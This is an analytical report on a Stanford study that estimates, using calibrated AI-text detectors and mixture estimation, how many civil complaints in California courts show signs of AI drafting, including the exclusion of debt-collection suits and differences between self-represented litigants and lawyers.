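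Pangram's results are much less consistent when a model has reworked a person's writing. In one collection of essays, Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% after a model had made only minor corrections and 94.3% after a model had rewritten them while keeping the content. In another collection, it flagged 42.8% of human documents that a model had paraphrased. A model did change the words in these texts, so calling the flags false positives would be misleading, and the Stanford study's broad definition would count all of the texts as AI-assisted. But two plaintiffs who used a chatbot in much the same way could easily get different results. People can also rework AI text to make it harder to detect.

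An older concern is that detectors treat non-native English speakers unfairly. Stanford researchers found in 2023 that detectors disproportionately flagged their essays, and Georgetown Law notes that this is relevant to people who represent themselves in court. Newer detectors seem to have largely fixed the problem, at least on the original test. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of that study's 91 essays by non-native writers.

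This evidence is encouraging but limited. With only 91 essays, the detector could plausibly flag none even if its true false-positive rate were as high as about 3%, and Masrour and colleagues caution that developers can easily train a detector on a published test. They also list fewer false positives on non-native English among the improvements over version 3.2, released earlier the same year, so that version still had the problem. None of the essays were legal documents. A plaintiff might also write a complaint in Spanish and have a chatbot translate it into English, and Pangram 4.1's documentation lists AI translations among the texts the detector is not meant to judge.

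## PhantomDocket and ScoreMix: estimating AI use from filings known to contain it

A detector that flags 10% of complaints at one setting and 98% at another can still be useful if researchers first measure how it scores documents of known origin. The Stanford team built PhantomDocket, a collection of such documents, to test and calibrate detectors. It then developed ScoreMix, a method that uses the scores of many filings to estimate prevalence, the share of filings that show signs of AI drafting.

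### The filings in PhantomDocket

PhantomDocket combines filings that almost certainly involved AI with a set of control filings. According to Focal News, the AI filings are nearly 1,000 real ones in which judges had flagged fake citations. The researchers found them through Charlotin's database, and Stanford HAI reports that the filings were full of "novel telltale signs". ScoreMix uses filings from before ChatGPT's release as its examples of human writing.

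Stanford HAI's announcement doesn't break down the AI filings by court or type, but about two-thirds of the American cases in the database in June 2026 were federal, and many of the filings were probably briefs. The study's estimates, however, are for complaints in state courts.

Good controls resemble the AI filings in document type, court, length, whether the filer had a lawyer, and everything else except the use of AI. If the AI filings were mostly federal briefs and the controls mostly state complaints, a detector could separate the two groups by telling briefs from complaints. It would then look accurate in the test but fail on real complaints. Stanford HAI calls the controls "carefully crafted" but does not list what the team matched.

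Epoch AI's test of commercial detectors shows how much care this takes. The group removed titles and headings from every passage so that a detector could not rely on the format. One model, GPT-5.5, wrote about 1.5 times the requested length, so Epoch AI cut its longest passages at the end of a sentence. That left only GPT-5.5's passages stopping in the middle of a thought, so Epoch AI removed this clue by deleting the last sentences of the other passages too.

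To calibrate a detector, researchers need old filings to measure false positives and filings known to contain AI text to measure how many it misses. In a study of federal courts, Pangram flagged one of 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. The old complaints show that false positives were rare, but they can't be used to estimate how many AI-assisted complaints Pangram missed. The true share in early 2026 was about 18% if Pangram caught all of them, but about 36% if it caught half. *The New Pro Se* (2026), another federal study, has the same limitation because it also sets its threshold using filings from before generative AI.

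The federal result also makes it unlikely that Pangram's ordinary labels produced the 98% figure in Santa Clara. A setting that flags nearly every complaint from 2026 would surely have flagged more than one in 800 old complaints, unless state complaints differ enormously from federal ones.

### How a mixture estimate works

Stanford HAI's announcement explains what ScoreMix reports but gives no formula. Mixture estimation is the general approach to this kind of problem, though ScoreMix may differ in the details.

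Suppose that the complaints filed in 2026 are a mixture of AI-assisted and human-written ones, and that p is the AI-assisted share. Their average detector score is then

average 2026 score = p × average AI score + (1 − p) × average human score

Researchers can measure the 2026 average directly. The hallucinated filings supply the average AI score and the old filings supply the average human score, so p is the only unknown. Solving for it gives

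p = (2026 average − human average) / (AI average − human average)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Old filings score 0.10 on average, hallucinated filings 0.80, and complaints from 2026 0.36. The 2026 complaints average 0.26 more than the old filings, and the human and AI averages are 0.70 apart, so p is 0.26/0.70, or about 37%. As a check, 37 complaints averaging 0.80 and 63 averaging 0.10 have a combined average of about 0.36.

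The estimate does not require identifying which complaints are AI-assisted. A complaint that scores 0.50, for example, could belong to either group.

The same reasoning works with the share of complaints above a threshold, which shows how calibration could reconcile the 10% and the 98%. The figures for old and hallucinated filings in this table are invented.

| Setting | Old filings flagged | Hallucinated filings flagged | 2026 complaints flagged | Estimated AI share |
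|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 27% | 10% | 35% |
| Loose | 97% | 100% | 98% | 33% |

The estimate is (10 − 1)/(27 − 1), or about 35%, for the strict setting and (98 − 97)/(100 − 97), or about 33%, for the loose one. These estimates are close, although the two settings' results differed widely before calibration.

The loose setting is still a poor choice. If it really flagged 96% of old filings instead of 97%, its estimate would rise from 33% to 50%. If the strict setting flagged 2% of old filings instead of 1%, its estimate would fall only from 35% to 32%. Calibration can correct for a badly chosen threshold, but the result is reliable only if the detector gives the two reference groups clearly different scores.

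Researchers used a related method before the Stanford study. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study of public documents, describes work from 2024 that estimated what share of a large body of text a language model had substantially modified. The method, called maximum likelihood, picks the share that makes the observed text most probable. For peer reviews written for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release, the estimate was 6.5% to 16.9%. Researchers later used the same method on scientific papers.

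A method that uses all the scores can catch errors that a method using only the average would miss. Suppose every plaintiff in 2026 had a chatbot lightly polish a complaint, and every complaint then scored exactly 0.36. The formula for averages would still give 37%, even though all the complaints had some AI assistance. The full set of scores would reveal the problem, because a true mixture in this example should have one cluster near 0.10 and another near 0.80.

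ScoreMix might treat these lightly polished complaints as human. It reports the share of filings that are more similar to the hallucinated filings than to the old ones, and the polished complaints' score of 0.36 is closer to the old filings' 0.10 than to the hallucinated filings' 0.80. That would be one reason for the researchers to call their estimate conservative.

If scores vary moderately within each group, a random sample of 1,000 complaints would usually give an estimate within about three percentage points of what the formula would give for all complaints. Errors in the two reference averages can be much larger than this sampling error, and collecting more complaints from 2026 does not reduce them.

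### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that ordinary AI-assisted complaints score like the hallucinated filings and that human-written complaints in 2026 score like the old ones. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. The next table keeps the invented 2026 average of 0.36 and changes the other two averages.

| Assumption | Human average | AI average | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
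| Both reference groups are accurate | 0.10 | 0.80 | 37% |
| Ordinary AI-assisted complaints score lower | 0.10 | 0.60 | 52% |
| Human legal style has drifted toward AI style | 0.15 | 0.80 | 32% |
| Both changes | 0.15 | 0.60 | 47% |

The second row shows the main reason to call the estimate conservative. People who file invented citations have often done little to check or change what the chatbot gave them, so their filings may contain more AI text than other AI-assisted filings. A more careful plaintiff might rewrite the facts, delete a weak claim and shorten the rest. If such complaints score 0.60 on average, it takes more of them to raise the 2026 average to 0.36, and the share rises to 52%. Using 0.80 instead would underestimate that share by 15 points.

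Rewriting AI text can make it much harder to detect. In one study that Georgetown Law cites, paraphrasing cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Newer detectors may handle paraphrased text better, but any AI-assisted complaint that scores like a human-written one will count as human-written in a mixture estimate.

Drift in human style toward AI text has the opposite effect, making the estimate too high. Lawyers and plaintiffs now read a lot of AI text and may pick up its habits. Requarth, in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, mentions a writer who reads and imitates AI text before writing her own. If this raised the human average to 0.15, p would be 0.21/0.65, or about 32%. A change in the kinds of cases people file could also make the estimate too high. If employment complaints had always scored higher than property complaints, for example, an increase in employment cases would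 look like an increase in AI use.

Drift is unlikely to explain the whole rise in Santa Clara. In the invented example, the average for human-written complaints would have to climb from 0.10 to 0.36 in about four years. Legal writing relies heavily on templates and old forms, so its style probably changes more slowly than that. Small amounts of drift matter more for the years just after ChatGPT's release. If the average in 2023 had been 0.12, the formula would give an AI share of 3%, but a drift of 0.02 in human style could account for all of it.

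The near-zero result for 2022 is also a check on the method. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so an estimate of 10% or 20% would have meant something was wrong. The check is stronger if the researchers tested the method on old filings they had left out of the calibration, because a method calibrated on a set of filings as examples of human writing will find little AI use in those same filings.

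A single human average may not suit every group of filers either. Suppose that human-written complaints score 0.05 on average when plaintiffs represent themselves and 0.15 when lawyers write them, because lawyers use more boilerplate, and that each group's 2026 complaints average 0.36. With a shared human average of 0.10, the estimate is 37% for both groups. With separate averages, it is 41% for self-represented plaintiffs and 32% for lawyers. Comparisons between groups are therefore safer if the researchers calibrate the detector separately on each group's old filings.

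Researchers in other fields face the same difficulty. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) used Pangram to analyze campaign websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 candidates for US office. It found significantly less AI content from incumbents' campaigns than from challengers'. The paper treats Pangram's output as "an estimate subject to error" because the detector's accuracy varies with the length and type of text. If incumbents wrote longer or more formal texts than challengers, detector error could explain some of the difference.

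### Do careless filers represent everyone who uses AI?

The hallucinated filings come from people whom a court caught, and these people differ from other AI users. Many had no lawyer. Liu and colleagues point out that self-represented litigants usually cannot search commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. A lawyer using the same chatbot for the same task would be more likely to remove a fake citation before filing, and the document would then never enter the database of hallucinated filings.

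*Commit or Abstain?* cites an evaluation in which general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal queries, far more often than legal research tools did in a separate evaluation. The tests may not be directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the hallucinated filings also over-represent users of ordinary chatbots. Research tools still appear in the record, though. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

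Many other AI users probably don't appear in the database. Hicks cites a Law360 Pulse survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at firms between academic years, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Senior lawyers normally review what these students write. A complaint that has passed through an associate, a chatbot and a partner may read quite differently from one that a plaintiff copied straight from ChatGPT.

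The reference group may also over-represent older or weaker models, and a detector calibrated on their prose might miss complaints written with newer ones. If newer models invent fewer citations, their users are less likely to get caught. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that 1,264 of the 2,203 matters on one public tracker dated from 2026, so recent cases are well represented, though some of those filings will be months older than the rulings.

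Most of these differences would make the hallucinated filings score higher than ordinary AI-assisted complaints, which would make the estimate too low. One difference would have the opposite effect, because some people use a chatbot only for research and write the document themselves, as Steven Schwartz did in *Mata*. Their filings contain invented citations but mostly human prose.

Suppose a fifth of the hallucinated filings were human prose of this kind and scored 0.10. For the whole group to average 0.80, the other four-fifths would have to average 0.975. If the AI-assisted complaints of 2026 all resembled those four-fifths, p would be 0.26/0.875, or about 30%, and the estimate of 37% would be too high. The researchers call their estimate conservative, which is plausible but depends on how much AI prose the reference filings contain. Someone could check this by reading a sample of the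 filings alongside the court's findings and the filers' own explanations, then repeating the estimate without the doubtful filings.

The case for using these filings is still strong because the alternatives have worse problems. Complaints researchers generate with a chatbot lack the changes real litigants make. If researchers surveyed plaintiffs about their AI use, some would not remember and others would not admit it.

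### An estimate for a group and a verdict on one complaint

A judge cannot tell from a good county-level estimate whether a particular plaintiff used AI. That requires a different calculation, and a detector accurate enough for the county estimate may be too unreliable for an individual case.

Suppose that 35% of 2,000 complaints are AI-assisted, and that a detector catches 80% of the AI-assisted ones with a false-positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 560 of the 700 AI-assisted complaints and 65 of the 1,300 human-written ones. About one in ten of the 625 flagged complaints is therefore human-written.

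This is a good estimate for the group as a whole. The detector flagged 31% of the complaints when the true share was 35%, because the false flags partly offset the missed complaints, and a researcher who knew the two error rates could correct the difference exactly. That correction would not help the 65 people whom the detector wrongly flagged.

The same detector's flags are much less reliable when AI use is rare. If only 5% of the 2,000 complaints are AI-assisted, it flags 80 of those 100 complaints and 95 of the 1,900 human-written ones, so more than half of the flagged complaints are human-written. A flag on a complaint from early 2023, when few people used chatbots to draft them, is therefore much weaker evidence than a flag on one from 2026.

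A lower false-positive rate greatly reduces the share of flagged complaints that are human-written. The table shows this share, assuming in each case that the detector catches 80% of AI-assisted complaints.

| True AI share | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 54.3% | 10.6% |

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that anyone who uses a detector should first decide how many false accusations are tolerable, a limit they call a policy cap. They tested four detectors on texts of various topics and lengths, and only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. Pangram flagged one of 800 old federal complaints, which would also meet the cap, though with a sample of that size the true rate could be slightly above 0.5%. Anyone using Pangram in a Santa Clara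 case would need a similar test on old complaints from that court, with the same version and settings.

Detectors may become more reliable at classifying individual complaints. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) argues in its full title that the most capable models can "unmask" a text's human or AI author. But a detector would still need to distinguish a complaint drafted by a chatbot from one drafted by a person and polished by a chatbot. Courts might treat these differently, and many complaints probably fall somewhere between them.

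Results can also change when someone repeats a test. Requarth describes how James Taranto of *The Wall Street Journal* used Pangram's website to check three opinion articles that a paper linked to Pangram had identified as AI-generated. He got different results, including a verdict of "100% human" for one of them. He may have used another version of the detector or a slightly different copy of the text. In a sample of 1,000 complaints, such changes would largely cancel out if upward and downward shifts were equally common, but for a single article, a change can determine whether the writer is accused of using AI.

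Lawyers have begun to use detector results against particular opponents. In a voter fraud case in the Northern District of Texas, Department of Justice lawyers ran the defense's filings through Pangram and told the court that the case had become "defense by ChatGPT", according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), a summary of 404 Media's reporting. Mario Herrera, one of the defense lawyers, rejected that label and said that he and his co-counsel had used AI tools under time pressure after she had a medical emergency.

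The detector probably added little in this case. The court had recently begun to require lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI, and the lawyers disclosed in some of the defense filings that an AI tool had helped prepare parts of them. That disclosure is better evidence of AI use than a score, but it doesn't show how much of the text the tool wrote or whether the lawyers checked it. Georgetown Law calls detector results "a limited signal, not a verdict". When a filer denies using AI, a high score might justify asking for drafts or chat records, which can show how the filer wrote the document.

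## Estimates for the county courts and the exclusion of debt cases

The Stanford team applied its calibrated detectors to complaints from four state courts. In Santa Clara, hardly any complaints from 2022 showed signs of AI-assisted drafting, but over a third of those the team examined from 2026 did. KQED reports a 2026 figure of "more than a third" for Santa Clara and San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases.

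The headline figures are hard to judge because they cover only two of the four courts and come without the number of complaints, the sampling method, the months of 2026 in the sample, or any range of uncertainty.

### Santa Clara and San Francisco

"More than a third" probably means between 34% and 40%, since a higher share would likely have been described as something like "two in five". The San Francisco figure is less certain because KQED's wording could mean that each county passed one-third or that the two did so combined. If the researchers examined equal numbers of complaints from each county, and the shares were 40% in Santa Clara and 30% in San Francisco, the combined share would be 35%. The headline would then be accurate even though San Francisco had not reached a third.

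The share of complaints drafted with AI is also hard to estimate for the years between 2022 and 2026. Focal News reports that 19% of Santa Clara complaints by self-represented litigants showed signs of AI in 2024. If lawyers used AI less than self-represented litigants that year, as they did in 2026, the county's overall share in 2024 was below 19%. Most of the rise would then have come between 2024 and 2026, well after ChatGPT's release.

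The 2026 sample cannot cover the whole year, because the researchers published their results on 19 November. If AI use was still growing, the full-year share will be higher than the reported share. For example, if the share rose steadily from 30% in January to 42% in December, it would average about 33% over the first six months and 36% over the whole year.

Stanford HAI describes the Santa Clara figure as a share of "examined" complaints, while KQED describes it as a share of lawsuits filed. The two shares are the same only if the examined complaints are typical of all those filed. A court might not put every complaint online, and software might fail to read some scans, particularly handwritten ones. Most handwritten complaints are probably drafted without AI, so a study that left them out would overestimate the AI share.

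Chance affects the result less when the sample of complaints is larger. If a detector made no mistakes and the true share was 35%, a random sample of 100 complaints would usually come within about nine percentage points of it, and a sample of 1,000 within three. Real detectors make mistakes, and correcting for them widens the range. The strict setting in the earlier invented example flags 10% of the 2026 complaints, 1% of old filings and 27% of hallucinated ones. With 1,000 complaints from 2026, the flagged share would be accurate to within about two points, but the estimate of AI use only to within about seven. An error of that size would not explain a rise from near zero to a third, but it might explain a five-point gap between two counties.

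### Who files debt collection suits

In a debt collection suit, a business asks the court to order a person to pay an overdue bill. The plaintiff may be the original creditor, such as a bank or a hospital, or a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid accounts from creditors and tries to collect them. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) reports that in Utah, Minnesota and Michigan about half of these cases have historically been for less than $2,000. Most arise from credit cards, other bank debt or medical bills.

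A few companies file most of the debt suits. The table shows the share filed by the ten most active plaintiffs in each of six states, using figures Pew took from the consulting firm January Advisors.

| State | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 63.9% | 80.2% |
| North Dakota | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Minnesota | 53.2% | 66.4% |
| Wisconsin | 37.4% | 49.2% |
| Indiana | 27.7% | 47.4% |
| Virginia | 31.4% | 47.4% |

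The debt buyer LVNV Funding filed 23% of all debt suits in 2025 in the four states with data, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). It filed nearly five times as many as in 2019. A lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center told GBH News (2026) that large out-of-state companies file most of the debt suits in Massachusetts.

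A company that sues thousands of people over the same kind of debt can keep one complaint template and have a program fill in the defendant's name, the account number, the balance and the dates. Engstrom, the Stanford law professor, says in The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026) that technology has made it easier to buy and analyze large batches of overdue accounts. Each additional suit now costs less, so collectors can make money on smaller balances.

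State law may make the complaints even more alike. California is one of several states that require documents to back up a debt claim, so every debt buyer has to cover much the same points. *More Paper in California* (2024), by researchers at the Debt Collection Lab and the University of California, Berkeley, found that a 2014 California law of this kind reduced default judgments for at least a few years and delayed judgments in suits by third-party collectors by ten weeks.

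Fewer than 9% of defendants in California debt cases respond, according to research cited in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), so the court usually has only the plaintiff's complaint and documents. The Los Angeles Superior Court alone sends as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases to its staff for manual review each year.

The court's review of default judgments misses errors. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a default judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that called for a smaller award, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment. Companies with lawyers and standard templates had brought many of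 these cases, so professionally produced complaints can be wrong whether or not a chatbot helped draft them.

### How large a share of civil cases they are

National estimates of the share of civil cases that are debt suits vary widely. An older Pew study, which The Indiana Lawyer's *As more creditors go to court, defaults increase* describes, found that one in four civil cases sought payment of overdue bills. Pew later calculated that there were up to 4.7 million debt suits in 2022. State courts received 11.3 million civil cases that year, according to National Center for State Courts figures in Law360, so debt suits could have made up as much as 42% of them. The true share may well be lower, since 4.7 million is Pew's upper estimate and the two totals may define civil cases differently.

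The share in California is harder to estimate. Stanford Law School lists debt collection among the types of case that dominate civil dockets in Los Angeles, alongside evictions, foreclosures and family matters, but gives no percentage. None of the case records Pew describes are from California. For Santa Clara and San Francisco, a quarter and 40% are both reasonable guesses. Both counties have high incomes, which might mean fewer unpaid bills per resident, and many businesses that could file other kinds of suit.

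### Reasons to leave debt cases out

The headline figure comes with no explanation for the exclusion. The reasons given here are inferences from how debt suits work.

The most convincing reason to exclude debt cases is that thousands of complaints from one template reflect a single drafting decision. A county might receive 10,000 civil complaints a year, 2,000 of them from one debt buyer. If the company's lawyer asks a chatbot to rewrite the template, the county's AI share rises by 20 percentage points, although only one person has changed how they work. If the lawyer goes back to the old template, the share falls by the same amount. A researcher would learn very little from either change about how many people use AI to sue.

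Detector errors have the same problem. Calibration can correct for a detector's average error when its mistakes are spread across complaints from many different writers, but a mistake about one template repeats in every copy. If the detector wrongly flagged the debt buyer's standard paragraphs, it would wrongly flag all 2,000 complaints.

Including debt suits would also distort the trend. These filings slowed during the pandemic and then surged, for reasons that may have little to do with chatbots. For example, if 36% of other complaints and 2% of debt complaints showed signs of AI, an increase in debt suits from 25% to 40% of all filings would lower the overall AI share from 27.5% to 22.4%, even though neither group's rate had changed.

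These are good reasons to exclude debt cases from a study of how people draft lawsuits. They are less persuasive for a court administrator who wants to know what share of all filings was written with AI help, because the court also has to process debt complaints.

### What the exclusion does to the figure

The share for all civil complaints is a weighted average:

overall share = q × a + (1 − q) × b

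Here q is the share of complaints that are debt suits, a is the share of debt suits with signs of AI, and b is the share of other complaints with signs of AI. In an invented example, debt suits are 40% of filings, and signs of AI appear in 2% of debt suits and 36% of other complaints. The overall share is then 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 36%, or about 22%. Including debt suits changes the result from "more than a third" to "more than a fifth", even though no one's behavior has changed.

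The next table keeps the 36% for other complaints and varies the remaining two numbers, which are also invented.

| Debt suits as a share of filings | Overall share if 2% of debt suits show signs of AI | Overall share if 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 41.6% |
| 55% | 17.3% | 43.7% |

The first column of results is probably more accurate, though the second is possible. Many collection templates may predate ChatGPT, and companies have little need to rewrite a document that already works. But a few large filers could change which column is more accurate for a county within months by adopting new templates.

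Stanford HAI's announcement puts its findings under the heading "A Third of Cases", which a hurried reader could take to mean a third of all civil cases in the two counties. The study supports that figure only for cases other than debt collection.

The estimates also depend on which debt cases the researchers excluded. A builder who sues a homeowner over an unpaid invoice is collecting a debt, but the case has little in common with a debt buyer's bulk filing. The builder may have no lawyer and may well have asked a chatbot for help. Excluding every claim for an unpaid bill would have removed some of the complaints in which AI use is most likely, while excluding only consumer collections would have kept the builder's complaint in.

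A text detector would also miss much of the AI that debt collectors might use. A program can choose which accounts to sue on, check addresses, and fill in a template without writing a new sentence, so the complaint would read like one from 2019. Even if the researchers had included debt cases and found almost no AI drafting, collectors could still have been using AI heavily to decide whom to sue.

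### Other case types and court forms

The headline figure combines all non-debt complaints, with no separate shares for employment, housing, contract, injury and civil rights cases. AI use probably differs widely among these types. Someone who believes an employer fired them unfairly has a long story to tell and several possible legal claims, and a chatbot is well suited to organizing both. An injury lawyer who has filed hundreds of car accident cases already has a template and so has less need for a chatbot.

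Evictions could affect the figure more than any other group. Landlords file them in large numbers, and the complaints follow a standard pattern, much like those in debt suits. If evictions made up a quarter of the complaints in the study and none showed signs of AI, an overall share of 36% would mean that 48% of the other complaints did. If the researchers left evictions out, the share among those other complaints would be 36%.

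Pre-printed forms raise a similar question, because their standard text can mask AI-written additions. On California's complaint forms, the printed words are the same for everyone, and the plaintiff ticks boxes and adds a description of what happened. If a chatbot writes all 300 words that a plaintiff adds to a form with 1,500 printed words, a detector might score the added text 0.90 and the printed text 0.05. The average across all the words would then be 0.19, and the complaint would look human-written.

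Researchers can remove the printed text from form complaints and score only what the plaintiff added, but that leaves a short passage, and detectors generally do worse with less text. Researchers can also drop form complaints, but the result would then apply only to complaints that people wrote from scratch, where a chatbot is most useful. The AI-drafted share of all non-debt complaints would probably be lower. If the Stanford researchers scored the forms whole, their estimate is probably too low.

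Federal evidence suggests that the two kinds of complaint should be analyzed separately. *The New Pro Se* counted legal citations in complaints by people without lawyers and treated forms as a separate group. Among complaints not written on forms, those filed after ChatGPT's release and flagged by a detector as AI-written had a median of 6.01 citations per 1,000 words, compared with 3.98 for all those filed before the release. At these rates, a 3,000-word complaint would have about 18 citations, compared with 12 before the release.

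Form complaints showed the opposite pattern. Flagged forms had a median of 4.44 citations per 1,000 words, compared with 5.08 for forms filed before ChatGPT and 5.79 for later forms that the detector did not flag. This may be because chatbot users filled the boxes with long narratives, which spread a similar number of citations over more words. A study that combined forms with other complaints would blur both patterns, and its result would depend partly on how many plaintiffs used a form.

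### The national rise in contract cases

If more than a third of non-debt complaints in two large counties show signs of AI, AI may also be increasing the number of lawsuits. State courts took in about 11% more civil cases in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, than in 2022, and contract disputes drove the increase. Contract filings rose 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, according to the National Center's figures in Pew Charitable Trusts' report. This category can include debt collection, foreclosure and landlord-tenant cases.

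The argument for an AI effect rests on uneven growth across case types. Law360 reported that contract cases were rising, while real estate cases and tort cases, which include most injury claims, were not. It saw no economic explanation for the difference and suggested generative AI as a possible cause. The National Center similarly said in a June 2025 report that AI could make it easier for debt collectors to file more complaints.

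The timing counts strongly against chatbots as the main cause of the growth in contract filings. Filings rose 21% in 2022, when ChatGPT was publicly available for only about a month, and 15% in 2023. Whatever caused the 2022 rise could easily have continued into 2023 and produced some or all of that year's increase.

There are also economic explanations for the growth in debt suits. Filings had slowed during the pandemic, so part of the later growth was a return to normal. Pew Charitable Trusts links the continued rise in 2025 to inflation and record household debt. By then, some counties had far more debt suits than in 2019. St. Louis County, Missouri, had 198% of its 2019 total, and Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston, had 168%. A collector with more overdue accounts and cheaper ways to process them will file more suits even without using a language model to write them.

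Later figures fit this explanation. Contract cases rose another 11% in 2024, according to the State Justice Institute. The National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* reports that small claims filings grew from about 671,000 in 2021 to nearly 1 million in 2025, while tort and real property cases grew only modestly. The center attributes the growth to debt recovery, collections and other claims over fairly small sums, and concludes that civil litigation is not expanding broadly.

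That is not what one would expect if chatbots were encouraging large numbers of ordinary people to sue, because those people would bring injury claims and property disputes as well as contract cases. There could still be some effect that the totals don't show. For instance, a chatbot might help a tenant pursue a deposit in small claims court, and the national data would count that case together with a company's claim for a small unpaid bill. Diane Robinson's statement that court administrators do not know for certain whether AI is adding cases still fairly summarizes the national evidence.

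The Stanford estimate also cannot show whether AI has led to more lawsuits, because it measures a share. If a county received 5,000 non-debt complaints in both 2022 and 2026, the AI share could rise from zero to 36% without any additional lawsuits. The study's headline figure also excludes debt collection, which seems to account for much of the national growth. Annual counts of non-debt complaints in Santa Clara and San Francisco since 2019, with the pandemic years marked, would be more useful for detecting extra cases than the national total.

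## Complaints by people without lawyers and by lawyers

Focal News reports that 72% of the complaints people without lawyers filed in Santa Clara County in 2026 showed signs of AI-assisted drafting, up from 19% in 2024. About one-third of the complaints lawyers filed in the county in 2026 showed such signs.

If the rate for self-represented litigants rose steadily from 2024 to 2026, it would have been about 45% in 2025, although it may have risen in jumps as chatbots improved. The rates are for Santa Clara only, and San Francisco's could differ.

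Self-represented litigants probably file a small share of the county's complaints, so their rates are less certain than the lawyers' rate. If the sample included 100 of their complaints from each year, sampling error would be about nine percentage points for the 72% rate and eight for the 19% rate. Calibration would add more error, but chance is still very unlikely to explain a 53-point rise or a 39-point gap between self-represented litigants and lawyers.

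### Who files most of the AI-assisted complaints

The rate for all complaints depends on how many each group files:

overall share = s × 72% + (1 − s) × 33%

Suppose s, the share of complaints that self-represented litigants file, is 10%. Their complaints with signs of AI would then make up 7.2% of all complaints, and lawyers' would make up 29.7%, for a total of about 37%. Lawyers would have filed about four in five of the complaints with signs of AI, even though a lawyer's complaint is much less likely to show such signs than a self-represented litigant's.

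The table repeats the calculation for other values of s.

| Self-represented share of complaints | Overall share with signs of AI | Lawyers' part of the complaints with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 90% |
| 10% | 37% | 80% |
| 17% | 40% | 69% |
| 31% | 45% | 50% |
| 75% | 62% | 13% |

Self-represented litigants would account for most of the AI-assisted complaints only if they filed more than about 31% of all complaints.

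The last row uses a figure often cited in discussions of American courts. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports that panelists at a Stanford conference said three-quarters of litigants appear without a lawyer. That figure includes defendants, who don't write complaints. If self-represented litigants filed three-quarters of Santa Clara's complaints, the overall share would be 62%, and the researchers would hardly have described it as "more than a third".

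The 17% row uses the self-represented share of federal civil cases, which was 16.8% in fiscal year 2025 according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). This is the federal study in which Pangram flagged one of 800 old complaints. Shah and Levy note that state courts have simpler rules and more people without lawyers, so the share could be higher in Santa Clara. But it can't be much higher if the Stanford figures are right.

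If "more than a third" means 34% to 40%, and "about one-third" means 33% for lawyers, those figures imply that self-represented litigants filed roughly 3% to 18% of the complaints. If the lawyers' rate is 30% instead, the range becomes 10% to 24%. Even at 24%, lawyers would have filed 57% of the complaints with signs of AI.

The calculation assumes that both groups' rates exclude debt collection, as the headline figure does. Lawyers file the bulk debt suits, so including those suits would probably have lowered the lawyers' rate. A count of non-debt complaints signed by lawyers would settle the matter.

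Most AI-assisted complaints in Santa Clara probably come from lawyers. KQED's headline that AI is drafting more lawsuits "especially for people without lawyers" is correct about rates, but readers could easily take it to mean that most AI-assisted complaints come from people without lawyers.

### Reasons for the difference

Ho's explanation that self-represented litigants use AI in place of web searches and library visits helps explain the size of the gap. People who research a claim in a library still have to write the complaint themselves, while those who ask a chatbot the same questions get paragraphs they can paste into it. Researching one's rights can therefore leave traces of AI in the complaint, which it did not do in 2019.

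Hicks writes that people who represent themselves often turn to AI because a lawyer isn't an option. Stanford Law School's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* includes the argument that policymakers should compare an imperfect tool with the help a person would otherwise have in court, which may be none. A lawyer already has training, old files and perhaps a paid legal database, so the same chatbot adds less.

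Some people go without a lawyer for reasons other than cost. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, who wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son Stanley. Zhong approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations. Some did not want to take on institutions with far more legal resources, and others worried about threats. Father and son then used AI to draft and file their complaints in early 2025. Zhong's job suggests that money may not have been the main obstacle. *The New Pro Se* similarly finds that the recent rise in federal self-representation does not closely match the financially constrained groups that dominate debates about access to the courts.

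Lawyers need less new text because they can often reuse a template. They also know which allegations a judge expects and will notice when a draft leaves one out or concedes something for no reason. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Ho has a similar worry about arguments that cite no fake cases but are still unreliable. A lawyer who catches such problems will rewrite the passage, which also removes some of the chatbot's style.

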